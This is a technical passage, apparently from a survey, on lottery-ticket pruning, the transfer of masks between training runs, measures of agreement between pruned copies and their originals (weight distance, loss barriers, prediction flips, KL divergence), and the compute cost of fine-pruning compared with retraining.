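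Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, raised a more basic objection. A ticket has to match the full network, and this is easier if the full network was badly trained. They repeated an experiment on ResNet-20 at a low learning rate of 0.005:

| Length of training | Full network | Lottery ticket | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 epochs, as in the 2018 experiments | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
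| 160 epochs | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

After 78 epochs the ticket is close to the full network, but after 160 epochs the gap is more than two points. The full network reaches 92.3% with a learning rate of 0.1, far above the ticket.

Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket must match the full network at the full network's best settings, and it must clearly beat both the same mask with new random weights and a small unpruned network with the same number of weights. A "secondary prize" ticket need only match the full network at the same learning rate. They searched networks from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50 on four datasets and found no clear jackpot tickets, and secondary prizes only on the smaller datasets.

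They also suggest why the learning rate matters. When it is low, weights that start out large tend to end up large, so a mask that keeps the largest final weights also suits the initial ones. A high learning rate removes this correlation, so the initial values have no advantage over new random ones.

These experiments reset the weights to step 0. Ma and colleagues examined rewinding separately and found that it consistently improved accuracy. So there is strong evidence that sparse networks can train well from an early checkpoint, but the evidence that they can do so from the initial random weights is limited to small networks and favourable settings.

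### Moving a mask to new starting weights

A mask refers to positions in the network, and training can give the same position a different role in each run, so a mask found in one run may not work with other starting weights. A mask that worked with any starting weights would be much more useful, since one compute-intensive search could serve many training runs.

In the four-weight network, (2, −3, 4, 1), magnitude pruning removes the fourth weight, and the output for x = 1 stays at 8. If a second training run had produced the same network with its units swapped, (−3, 2, 1, 4), the same mask would remove the outgoing weight of 4, and the output for x = 1 would drop from 8 to 0. To have the same effect, the mask must be swapped along with the units so that it removes the third weight.

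Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, apply this idea to real networks. They train network A and find a mask for it by iterative magnitude pruning. Then they train a second full network, B, from different random weights. For each layer l, they run training examples through both networks and look for the reordering of A's units that makes their activations most similar to B's:

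$$\pi_l = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \lVert Z_l^B - \pi Z_l^A\rVert$$

Z_l^A and Z_l^B hold the activations, with one row per unit and one column per example, and π is a matrix that reorders the rows. A standard algorithm finds the best reordering for a single layer. Doing this for all layers together is NP-hard, so Adnan and colleagues go through the layers one at a time and accept an approximate answer.

Reordering the units of a layer rearranges the rows of its weight matrix and the columns of the next one. The mask has to follow the same pattern:

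$$m_l' = \pi_l\, m_l\, \pi_{l-1}^{\top}$$

Finally, they take B's weights from an early epoch k, apply the reordered mask and train the sparse network. These are the accuracies at 90% sparsity with k = 25:

| Network and dataset | A's mask with A's own early weights | A's mask with B's early weights | Reordered mask with B's early weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
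| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

Reordering helped in every case. It closed most of the gap in the widest network, where the matching is more accurate, but only about a quarter of it on ImageNet. This suggests that misplaced units are one reason masks don't transfer, but because the reordering is imperfect, it is unclear how much of the remaining gap has other causes.

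The method doesn't work well from random initial weights (k = 0). The ordinary ResNet-20 then reached 88.6% with the reordered mask and 88.5% without reordering. Even A's mask with A's own initial weights gave only 89.5%.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The reordering depends on the activations of a trained network B, so the full procedure requires training a second full network before the sparse one. Matching the units earlier in B's training reduces the compute needed, but Adnan and colleagues state that they aimed to understand lottery tickets, not to make training more efficient. They were also interested in finding varied solutions, since a ticket retrained from its own early weights tends to reach nearly the same solution.

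### Masks that work without training any weights

Masking alone can raise a network's accuracy well above chance. Zhou and colleagues applied a mask derived from a small trained MNIST network to that network's initial random weights, without training them. Accuracy rose from the 10% expected by chance to nearly 40%. A mask that kept only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign raised it to about 80%. The researchers called such masks "supermasks".

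Their explanation is that masking is itself a form of training. Magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that were moving towards zero, so setting them to zero takes them roughly where training would have taken them. They also trained the mask directly. Each weight kept its random value and had a score that set its probability of staying in the network, and gradient descent adjusted only the scores. In the best variant, which also replaced the random values with signed constants and rescaled them, the MNIST network reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. A network with six convolutional layers reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

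Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that good masks of this kind exist under certain conditions. Let F be any target network with ReLU units, l layers, d inputs and n units per layer. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- No input vector is longer than 1.
- The weight matrices of F are bounded: none can lengthen a vector, and no single weight exceeds 1/√n_in in magnitude, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer.
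- The random network G has 2l layers, and its weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.
- The width of G is at least a certain polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a mask m for which the pruned random network G_m is within ε of F on every allowed input:

$$\sup_{\lVert x\rVert\le 1}\,|G_m(x)-F(x)|\le\epsilon$$

The number of weights left in G_m is at most a constant multiple of the number in F.

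The proof imitates the target's weights one at a time. Suppose F multiplies an input x by 0.5. Among many random units attached to x, one may have an incoming weight near 0.625 and an outgoing weight near 0.8, and another may have −0.625 and −0.8. Together they compute

$$0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.625x)-0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.625x)=0.5x$$

The mask keeps these two and removes the other connections from x. A random pair of units is suitable with probability on the order of ε/d, so a layer with many more than d/ε units almost certainly contains a suitable pair. Each layer of F needs two layers of G, so G is twice as deep.

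This is a stronger statement than the original hypothesis because no weight needs training. But it applies to a random network that is deeper and much wider than the target, not to the architecture someone wants to copy. It also requires removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that removing only whole units from a random two-layer network achieves no more than training its last layer would.

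The existence of a mask implies nothing about how much data or computation is needed to find it. A network with 270,000 weights has 2^270,000 possible masks. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every distribution of data. Practical searches may still find good masks, but they use training data and computation, as ordinary training does.

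### Faster search

Iterative magnitude pruning is slow because every round includes a training run. Ma and colleagues count 11 rounds to reach about 90% sparsity, or 1,760 epochs if each round lasts 160. Several faster methods prune before training, scoring each weight by its estimated effect on the loss or the gradients. Their masks give lower accuracy than those from iterative magnitude pruning, and randomly shuffling the masks within each layer does not reduce their accuracy. These methods evidently determine how many weights each layer needs, but not which ones.

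Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, propose a method that chooses all the weights together. It starts with a short period of ordinary training, then freezes the weights and gives each one a probability of staying in the network. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation:

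$$s_j=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(\alpha_j)+\varepsilon_j}{\tau}\right)$$

Here α_j is the probability of keeping weight j, ε_j is random noise, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and logit is its inverse. With a small τ, most values of s_j lie near 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities so that the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the full network at the same early stage. A penalty pushes the network towards the desired sparsity. At the end, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them as usual.

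Arora and Teuscher compared it with iterative magnitude pruning and rewinding. The times cover both the search and the final training:

| Network | Sparsity | Concrete Ticket Search | Time | Pruning with rewinding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 98.2% | 81.7% | 7.9 minutes | 83.5% | 78.7 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 99.3% | 74.0% | 7.9 minutes | 68.3% | 95.2 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 99.7% | 58.8% | 7.9 minutes | 55.7% | 108.3 minutes |
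| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 66.3% | 20.7 hours | 71.3% | 35.2 hours |

For ResNet-50, the rewinding method removed 54% of the weights per round instead of the usual 20%, which would have taken too long. Shuffling the new method's masks within each layer did reduce accuracy, so the choice of individual weights mattered.

Concrete Ticket Search is much faster than rewinding, but these sparse networks are poor substitutes for the full ones, which reached 92.1% accuracy (ResNet-20) and 74.8% (ResNet-50). At the lower sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy, Concrete Ticket Search could not match it. The new method also takes more epochs than ordinary training, which takes 160 for the full ResNet-20. At 98.6% sparsity on that network, Concrete Ticket Search took 320 epochs, a quicker version took 180, and rewinding took 3,058.

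## How close the copy stays to the original, in weights and in behaviour

Jia and colleagues consider a derived model close enough to the original if its test performance is comparable. But a retrained model can reach comparable accuracy with a different solution. To check whether the solution is the same, researchers compare the two models' weights, answers and output probabilities, and test networks whose weights lie between those of the two models.

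### Four measures of closeness

The distance between two lists of weights W and W′ is

$$\lVert W-W'\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (W_i-W'_i)^2}$$

The distance between the original's weights and the copy's has no natural scale, so it is useful mainly when compared with another distance, such as the one between two separately trained models. It can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Swapping the two units in the four-weight network moves the weights by 8.2 without changing any output, while pruning the last weight moves them by only 1 but changes the output for negative inputs.

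The loss barrier measures how much worse the networks on the straight line between two models are than the models themselves. For weights W¹ and W² and a loss L, Adnan and colleagues define it as

$$B(W^1,W^2)=\sup_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)W^1+\alpha W^2\big)-\big((1-\alpha)L(W^1)+\alpha L(W^2)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of a network on the line, and the second is the average of the two models' own losses, weighted by how near each model is to that network. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. If the four-weight network's own outputs are treated as correct, the network and its swapped version both have zero loss, but their average has a mean squared error of about 32 over x = 1 and x = −1, so the barrier between them is at least that high. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses test error instead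 of loss and ignores barriers smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

Accuracy sets limits on prediction agreement. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they must disagree on at least |a₁ − a₂| of the inputs, and they can disagree on at most (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂). For two models that each get 900 of 1,000 images right, the range is 0% to 20%, depending on how their errors overlap:

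| Errors of the two models | Images that only one model gets right | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 images, same wrong answers | 0 | 0% |
| Same 100 images, different wrong answers | 0 | 10% |
| 50 images in common, same wrong answers | 100 | 10% |
| 10 images in common, same wrong answers | 180 | 18% |
| No images in common | 200 | 20% |

An overlap of ten images is what chance would produce if the errors were unrelated.

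A model usually gives a probability for every possible answer, and KL divergence compares these probabilities. If the original gives answer v the probability p(v) and the copy gives it q(v), the divergence for one input is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

and researchers usually average it over many inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Suppose the original is 90% sure that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog, and the copy is 60% sure. Both answer "cat", and the divergence is 0.23. If the original gives "cat" 51% and the copy gives it 49%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the answer has changed. So a small divergence doesn't guarantee equal answers, and a large one doesn't prove that they differ.

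### Retrained tickets and the pruned network

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, applied all four measures to lottery tickets. Their main experiment trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 32,000 steps. Between steps 5,000 and 8,000, they gradually set 80% of the weights to zero, choosing them by magnitude, and then kept training the rest. They applied the resulting mask to the weights from step 2,000, around the sixth epoch, and retrained this ticket five times with different random seeds.

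They made two other sets of five networks for comparison. The networks in the first set had the same mask but started from random weights. They trained and pruned the networks in the second set separately, each from its own random start and with its own mask. The second set included the pruned network.

| Networks | Average accuracy | Disagreement with the pruned network | Disagreement with each other | Accuracy of all five combined |
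|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets from early weights | 75.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 76.3% |
| Separately trained and pruned | 75.7% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 77.8% |
| Same mask, random weights | 71.2% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 74.1% |

The tickets and the separately trained networks are equally accurate, but the tickets' answers are much closer to the pruned network's. The tickets differ from the pruned network only slightly more than they differ from each other, so most of the 9% difference seems to come from the randomness of retraining. Part of the 20% in the last row reflects lower accuracy.

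Combining several models' predictions helps when the models make different mistakes. Doing so raised accuracy by only half a point for the tickets, compared with about two points for the separately trained networks and three for those with random starting weights.

After training, the tickets' weights were an average distance of 39 from those of the pruned network, compared with 216 for networks that started from random weights. The straight line from a ticket to the pruned network had no loss barrier, but the line from a randomly initialised network did. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution.

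They repeated the experiment on LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, at 95% sparsity. Here the tickets started from the initial random weights. Even before training, the tickets were closer to the pruned network than new random weights were (a distance of 13.6 against 17.5), and after training they were more than three times closer.

This smaller experiment also included a case that resembles fine-pruning. When Evci and colleagues restarted training from the finished pruned weights, the result disagreed with the pruned network on 0.8% of the digits. The figure was 0.9% for tickets, 2.0% for separately pruned networks and 2.8% for random starting weights. Tickets, which restart from the initial weights, therefore ended up almost as close to the pruned network, at least on a task that was easy for all the networks.

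All these figures compare a ticket with a pruned network rather than a full one. Pruning took place during training, so the experiment had no finished full network. A ticket could disagree with a full original more than 9% of the time, since pruning may also change some answers.

Adnan and colleagues later found similar differences on other datasets, at 90% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, tickets from the same early weights disagreed on 3.5% of the images, while separately pruned networks disagreed on 9.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11.7% and 25.9%. When the researchers moved a mask to other starting weights and reordered it to fit, the resulting networks disagreed on 10.7% of images for CIFAR-10 and 27.8% for CIFAR-100, slightly more than separately pruned networks did. Reproducing a particular model's answers evidently requires the shared early weights as well as the mask.

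### What the mask adds to the early weights

A ticket combines a mask from the end of training with weights from near the beginning. The mask must contain some useful information from later training, since a random mask and a mask that removes the smallest weights at the early checkpoint both give worse results. Paul and colleagues describe this information geometrically.

A trained network lies in a region of weight settings that have equally low error and can be reached from it without crossing a barrier of higher error. A mask limits training to settings in which the removed weights are zero. Most masks would exclude this whole region, but Paul and colleagues argue that a mask from a successful round of pruning leaves part of it within reach. The mask therefore identifies which weights can be zero in a solution connected to the previous one.

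They tested this with iterative magnitude pruning on several networks, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they rewound the weights to step 5,000, there was no barrier between the solutions of successive rounds until the sparse networks could no longer match the full network's accuracy. Rewinding to step 0 or 1,250 gave solutions that were neither accurate enough nor connected. At moderate sparsity, a network was still within the region right after pruning, while at higher sparsity pruning moved it out and retraining brought it back.

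To explain why retraining returns to the same region, Paul and colleagues shifted the early weights in a random direction, as far as pruning shifts them. Whenever pruning could produce a matching network, training from the randomly shifted weights also led to a solution connected to the previous one. By that point in training, a shift of this size no longer changes which region the network reaches.

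The connection may not extend from the full network to the sparsest ticket. A barrier can separate the full network from the first pruned one, because the full network isn't yet stable at the rewinding point. Barriers can also separate networks several rounds apart, even when each network is connected to the next. Paul and colleagues found this on ImageNet between the first and last matching networks.

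Adnan and colleagues reached a different conclusion after correcting for variance collapse. Averaging the weights of two networks makes the activations of the hidden units vary less from input to input than in either network, and this alone can make the averaged network perform badly. After they rescaled the units of the in-between networks to restore the variation, the barrier between the full network and the sparse ones stayed small up to 90% sparsity.

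The two findings are compatible because Paul and colleagues measured the networks on the line without rescaling them. The corrected result supports the view that a ticket stays in the full network's region, but in a weaker sense, because the rescaled networks do not lie exactly on the line. Models connected in either sense can still give different answers. The ImageNet tickets had no barrier between them and the pruned network, but they gave different answers from it on 9% of the images.

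### Agreement after a brief retraining

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) compared pruned models with the unpruned original, DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures with 83.7% accuracy. Zhang removed individual weights with Wanda and retrained the rest for two epochs. Fine-pruning is similar but removes whole units.

Some models were retrained on the correct labels. Others learned by distillation, which means that the training target was the original's probabilities and the labels played no part. Zhang also fine-tuned the original on labels without pruning it, to separate the two effects. The table compares each model with the original on 5,000 images:

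| Sparsity | Retraining | Same answer as the original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | labels | 90.0% | 0.75 |
| 50% | labels | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| 70% | labels | 87.8% | 0.72 |
| 70% | distillation | 90.7% | 0.15 |
| 90% | labels | 65.1% | 1.46 |
| 90% | distillation | 67.0% | 1.03 |

Two epochs of fine-tuning changed the model's answers on a tenth of the images, even when no weights were removed. Removing half the weights did not increase this share, and removing 70% increased it by about two percentage points. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the share to 6.4% for the unpruned model.

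Fine-tuning on labels also made the models more confident, raising the average probability of the chosen answer from 78% to 89% in the unpruned model. This overconfidence accounts for much of the KL divergence, since rescaling the outputs to undo it removed 60% to 81% of the divergence in the models with up to 70% sparsity.

Distillation avoids the change in confidence, so at 70% sparsity it reduced the divergence to about a fifth of its value with label training. The share of answers that matched the original's rose by only three percentage points. Anyone with the original's weights can always use distillation, because running the original supplies the target probabilities. But distillation couldn't make up for severe pruning. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 61.5% with labels and 62.6% with distillation, and about a third of the answers differed from the original's.

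### Language models whose answers change while the score stays level

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is compressed. They pruned the language model Llama2-13b with Wanda and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. As they removed more weights, accuracy barely changed at first, but the share of flips rose steadily. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. In their tests of quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, including these changes would have increased the count on MMLU by 43%.

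Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a changed answer can be wrong in several ways and right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. A small disturbance changes the answer only where the margin is small, and the margin tends to be smaller where the model is wrong. In Llama2-70b, it averaged 0.76 for correct answers on MMLU and 0.43 for incorrect ones. Wrong answers therefore change more often, and enough of them become right to offset much of the loss.

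Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same effect in public test results, using 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the scores were equal, but in 128 of these the models had got different questions right. Singh's detailed examples concern quantization, so the ratio may be different for pruned models.

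Another measurement does include pruned models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 altered copies of 19 models, made by magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT, quantization and other methods. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often their most likely next word or word fragment differed. This share was almost equal to the total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the two models' probabilities:

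$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that about 5% of the choices differ.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. When a model's outputs shift by a small amount ε, the number of changed choices grows in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows in proportion to ε², so reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the number of changed choices. The conversion between KL divergence and changed choices also varied fourfold across models and texts, so comparing KL values from different reports can rank two copies in the wrong order. Felicio tested compressed models without retraining them and did not examine fine-tuning in general, so the near-equality with total variation may not hold for a pruned model after retraining.

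### Where copies diverge

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues studied the images on which pruned and unpruned classifiers disagree. According to *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025), Hooker's team found that these images were harder for people too and were more often mislabelled, of poor quality or crowded with several objects. Tropeano and colleagues looked for the same effect in text, using eight pruning methods.

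One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned versions of the language model BERT and compared the majority answer of each group. The table gives the share of test examples on which the majorities differed, for iterative magnitude pruning with two kinds of retraining:

| Sparsity | Fine-tuning | Rewinding to the initial weights |
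|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% |
| 70% | 12% | 16% |
| 90% | 16% | 30% |
| 99% | 66% | 66% |

Fine-tuning kept the pruned models closer to the unpruned ones up to 90% sparsity, except for BERT on film reviews, where rewinding gave slightly less disagreement at sparsities from 50% to 90%. Majority votes hide differences between individual runs, so these numbers aren't comparable with the disagreement between two single models.

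The texts on which the groups of pruned and unpruned models disagreed tended to be longer and more complex. Unpruned models were less accurate on these texts than on the full test set, and pruning reduced accuracy on them much more. In tasks where a document could belong to many categories, these texts appeared in both common and rare categories, so pruning can reduce accuracy on difficult examples even when their category is common.

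Pruning lowers accuracy far more on some categories than on others. When Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, accuracy on pictures of American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. It returned to 92% when Zhang put back only the removed weights in the parts of the network that this category relied on.

Rare facts are among the first things a language model loses when it is damaged. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda and SparseGPT, and tested them on 16 tasks. For questions about capital cities, they counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The more often a pair appeared together, the longer the model kept the right answer as the damage increased (median correlation 0.42).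 When a damaged model named a wrong capital, it usually chose one that was more common in Dolma than the right one.

Earlier studies disagreed about how compression affects knowledge of obscure subjects, and one found that it spared such knowledge. Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to what the studies counted. In their data, the frequency of the answer predicted whether a fact survived compression. After they controlled for that, the frequency of the country in the question had no predictive value.

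The form of the answer matters as well. Wang and Bagci describe the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after damage as

$$c = e^{-n h}$$

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing it from a list, and 2.1 times as large for writing it in a strict data format. Damage that leaves 90% of the ability to choose would thus leave about 86% of the ability to write the answer and 80% of the ability to format it. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss losses that a user would notice. These regularities hold only for short answers. In longer tasks the order was less stable, and pruning made reasoning in several steps more fragile.

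### What equal test performance establishes

Even the claim that two models are equally accurate needs a large enough test. Singh calculates how many questions it takes to show that the difference is smaller than a margin m. Let p_d be the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If the models are in fact equally accurate, a test with an 80% chance of confirming this needs about

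$$n=\left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

questions, where the factor 2.49 also limits the risk of a false confirmation to 5%. For the median value in Singh's data, p_d = 12%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 1,855 questions, and a margin of one point takes four times as many.

If two models have the same accuracy, that accuracy limits how often they can disagree, but the limit is useful only when accuracy is very high. Two models with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of the test inputs. For the ImageNet tickets, which have 75.7% accuracy, the limit is almost 49%, so their actual disagreement of 9% had to be measured.

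Equal scores also can't show that one model came from another, because the separately trained networks in Evci and colleagues' experiment were as accurate as the tickets. The scores also don't measure how the models behave on inputs outside the test, such as the backdoor triggers that fine-pruning targets.

Two copies can be equally faithful to the original and still differ greatly in usefulness. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Google's language model Gemma-3-4B on school mathematics problems. Both had the same KL divergence from the original and changed nearly the same share of its word choices. The version pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the version pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

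## What each shortcut costs compared with training

Fine-pruning and lottery-ticket sparsification need different inputs. Fine-pruning requires the original model's final weights and some data, which need not come from the original training set. Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on DCLM, a public collection of web text, without access to Meta's training data. Choosing which weights to prune takes even less data than retraining. For the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, Xu and colleagues used 128 passages of 8,192 tokens (words and word fragments) each, about a million tokens in total.

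To retrain a lottery ticket, the copier also needs the original model's initial or early weights. A finished model doesn't contain them because training overwrites them, so they exist only in saved checkpoints. The adversary in the 2021 threat model doesn't have the initial weights. The genuine training record contains early checkpoints, but Jia and colleagues have the prover encrypt it so that only the verifier can read it.

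Some developers publish such checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with checkpoints from throughout training, so anyone can prune the final model and reset the remaining weights to their early values. With most other models, a copier has only the final weights and must use a method that starts from them, such as fine-pruning or learning-rate rewinding.

### A small classifier, counted in steps

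For the ResNet-20 that Jia and colleagues trained in 78,000 steps, one epoch of fine-tuning adds 390 steps, or 0.5%. The copier also has to measure how active each unit is before pruning. Doing this on all 50,000 pictures adds about 0.17%, a third as much as an epoch of training, because it requires computing the network's outputs but not the gradients, which take about twice as much arithmetic. The total stays below 0.7%.

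Longer retraining reduces the saving. Zhuang Liu's team fine-tuned its pruned ImageNet networks for 20 epochs, about 22% of training from scratch. In a later reply, fine-tuning for 90 epochs gave better results but saved nothing, because that is as long as training from scratch.

Searching for a lottery ticket takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Removing 20% of the remaining weights after each complete training run leaves about 11% of them after ten runs. An eleventh run trains the final ticket, bringing the total to 858,000 steps on this network. Someone who already has both the initial and the final weights can skip the first run. The other ten take 780,000 steps, ten times as many as the original training and 2,000 times as many as the single epoch of fine-tuning.

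One-shot pruning avoids the repeated training runs. The copier chooses the mask from the final weights, returns the remaining weights to an early checkpoint and trains once. But the pruned networks became stable so early in training that retraining from a checkpoint at that point still takes 99% of the original steps for ResNet-20 and 94% for ResNet-50. Some tickets learn faster than the full network and can stop earlier. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the fastest reached their lowest held-out loss 3.5 times as fast as the full network, but finding them by iterative pruning takes far more steps than this saves.

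Retraining a lottery ticket from an early checkpoint takes nearly as many steps as ordinary training, and an iterative search for one takes many times more. The 2021 claim about sparsification is therefore hard to defend if it refers to lottery tickets, as its citation suggests. It is more plausible if it refers to setting some of the finished model's weights to zero and then fine-tuning the model briefly.

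### When zeros save time

A sparse network needs less arithmetic in principle, since there is no need to multiply by zero. If a chip could skip every zero, the eleven runs of the iterative search would take only as much computation as 4.6 runs of the full network:

$$1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^{10}=\frac{1-0.8^{11}}{1-0.8}\approx 4.6$$

Even on ideal hardware, the search would take 3.6 times as much computation as the original training, not counting the first run, which the original model's owner has already done.

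Most chips can't skip scattered zeros. They multiply matrices in blocks, and a zero takes up a place in the block like any other number. To skip the zeros, the software would have to store the positions of the nonzero weights and look them up separately, which often takes longer than the multiplications it avoids. Structured pruning doesn't have this problem because it leaves fewer or smaller matrices.

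Xu and colleagues measured the difference on Google's TPU v4 chips, which have no circuits for sparse matrices. The arithmetic in the table is for computing the outputs for 2,048 tokens, and the speed is for training:

| What they removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Operations needed | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9 trillion | 1.0× |
| Half the layers | 17.5 trillion | 1.9× |
| Part of every layer's width | 19.1 trillion | 1.4× |
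| Half the individual weights, unstructured | 16.5 trillion | 1.0× |
| Half the individual weights, 2:4 pattern | 16.5 trillion | 1.0× |

The sparse models need the least arithmetic in theory, but they train no faster than the full model. The 2:4 pattern speeds up a model after training, on NVIDIA chips that support it.

### Pruned weights compared with a random start

To measure how much training inherited weights replace, Xu and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, so they knew exactly how much training the parent had received. They pruned this parent and retrained the result on 50 billion new tokens. For comparison, they trained a network of the same shape from random weights, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The sparse networks kept the same mask whether their weights were inherited or random.

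They tested Wanda and SparseGPT, each with unstructured and 2:4 sparsity, and four structured methods. Two of these are versions of Minitron, a method from NVIDIA, which removes whole layers or makes every layer narrower. FLAP also removes parts of each layer, and Sheared LLaMA learns what to remove while it trains the weights. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning, with about half the weights removed:

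| Method | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned parent, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
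| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

After the same amount of retraining, the pruned starting point gave better results in every case, by 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points. The most accurate pruned model came within half a percentage point of the unpruned model it was made from, which scored 68.6%.

Models trained from a random start caught up in several cases when they were trained on all 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training from scratch can match structured pruning but not the finest sparse pruning. The averages fit this only loosely, since the structured methods FLAP and Sheared LLaMA stayed ahead, while SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern fell slightly behind. Most of these differences are also small. The standard deviations reported for the eight tests suggest an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in each average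 from the limited number of questions alone, and Xu and colleagues trained each model only once.

A model's performance straight after pruning poorly predicted its performance after retraining. Narrowing the parent's layers reduced its average accuracy to 33.5% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text to more than 36,000. Retraining brought the perplexity down to 9.0. Removing half the parent's layers instead left accuracy higher, at 41.5%, but after retraining this model was less accurate than the narrowed one.

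The advantage of the pruned start also depends on how much the copier removes. The next table shows it in percentage points after 50 billion tokens:

| Share of weights removed | Fewer layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

Xu and colleagues write that the advantage vanishes near 81%, but this happened only when they removed layers. At that point the network had two of its 32 layers left, which probably preserve little of what the parent computed. The narrow networks kept all their layers and still had an advantage of about five points.

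More training reduces the advantage as well. The network with half its layers was ahead by 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. The advantage lasted longer with some methods, and Sheared LLaMA was still 2.6 points ahead after 500 billion tokens.

A copier will often have a better parent model than the one in this experiment. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many. Xu and colleagues narrowed the layers of Meta's released model and retrained it on 10 billion tokens, after which its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.46. A network of the same shape that started from random weights did slightly worse, with a perplexity of 8.69, after training on 250 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the narrowed model's retraining used.

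### From tokens to computation

The number of tokens doesn't determine the amount of computation, because a larger network does more arithmetic for each token. A common estimate for the total is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Computing the outputs takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations again. The first part agrees with the 32.9 trillion operations in the table of training speeds, which is 2 × 8.03 billion weights × 2,048 tokens.

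| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 720 × 10²¹ |
| Parent trained by Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
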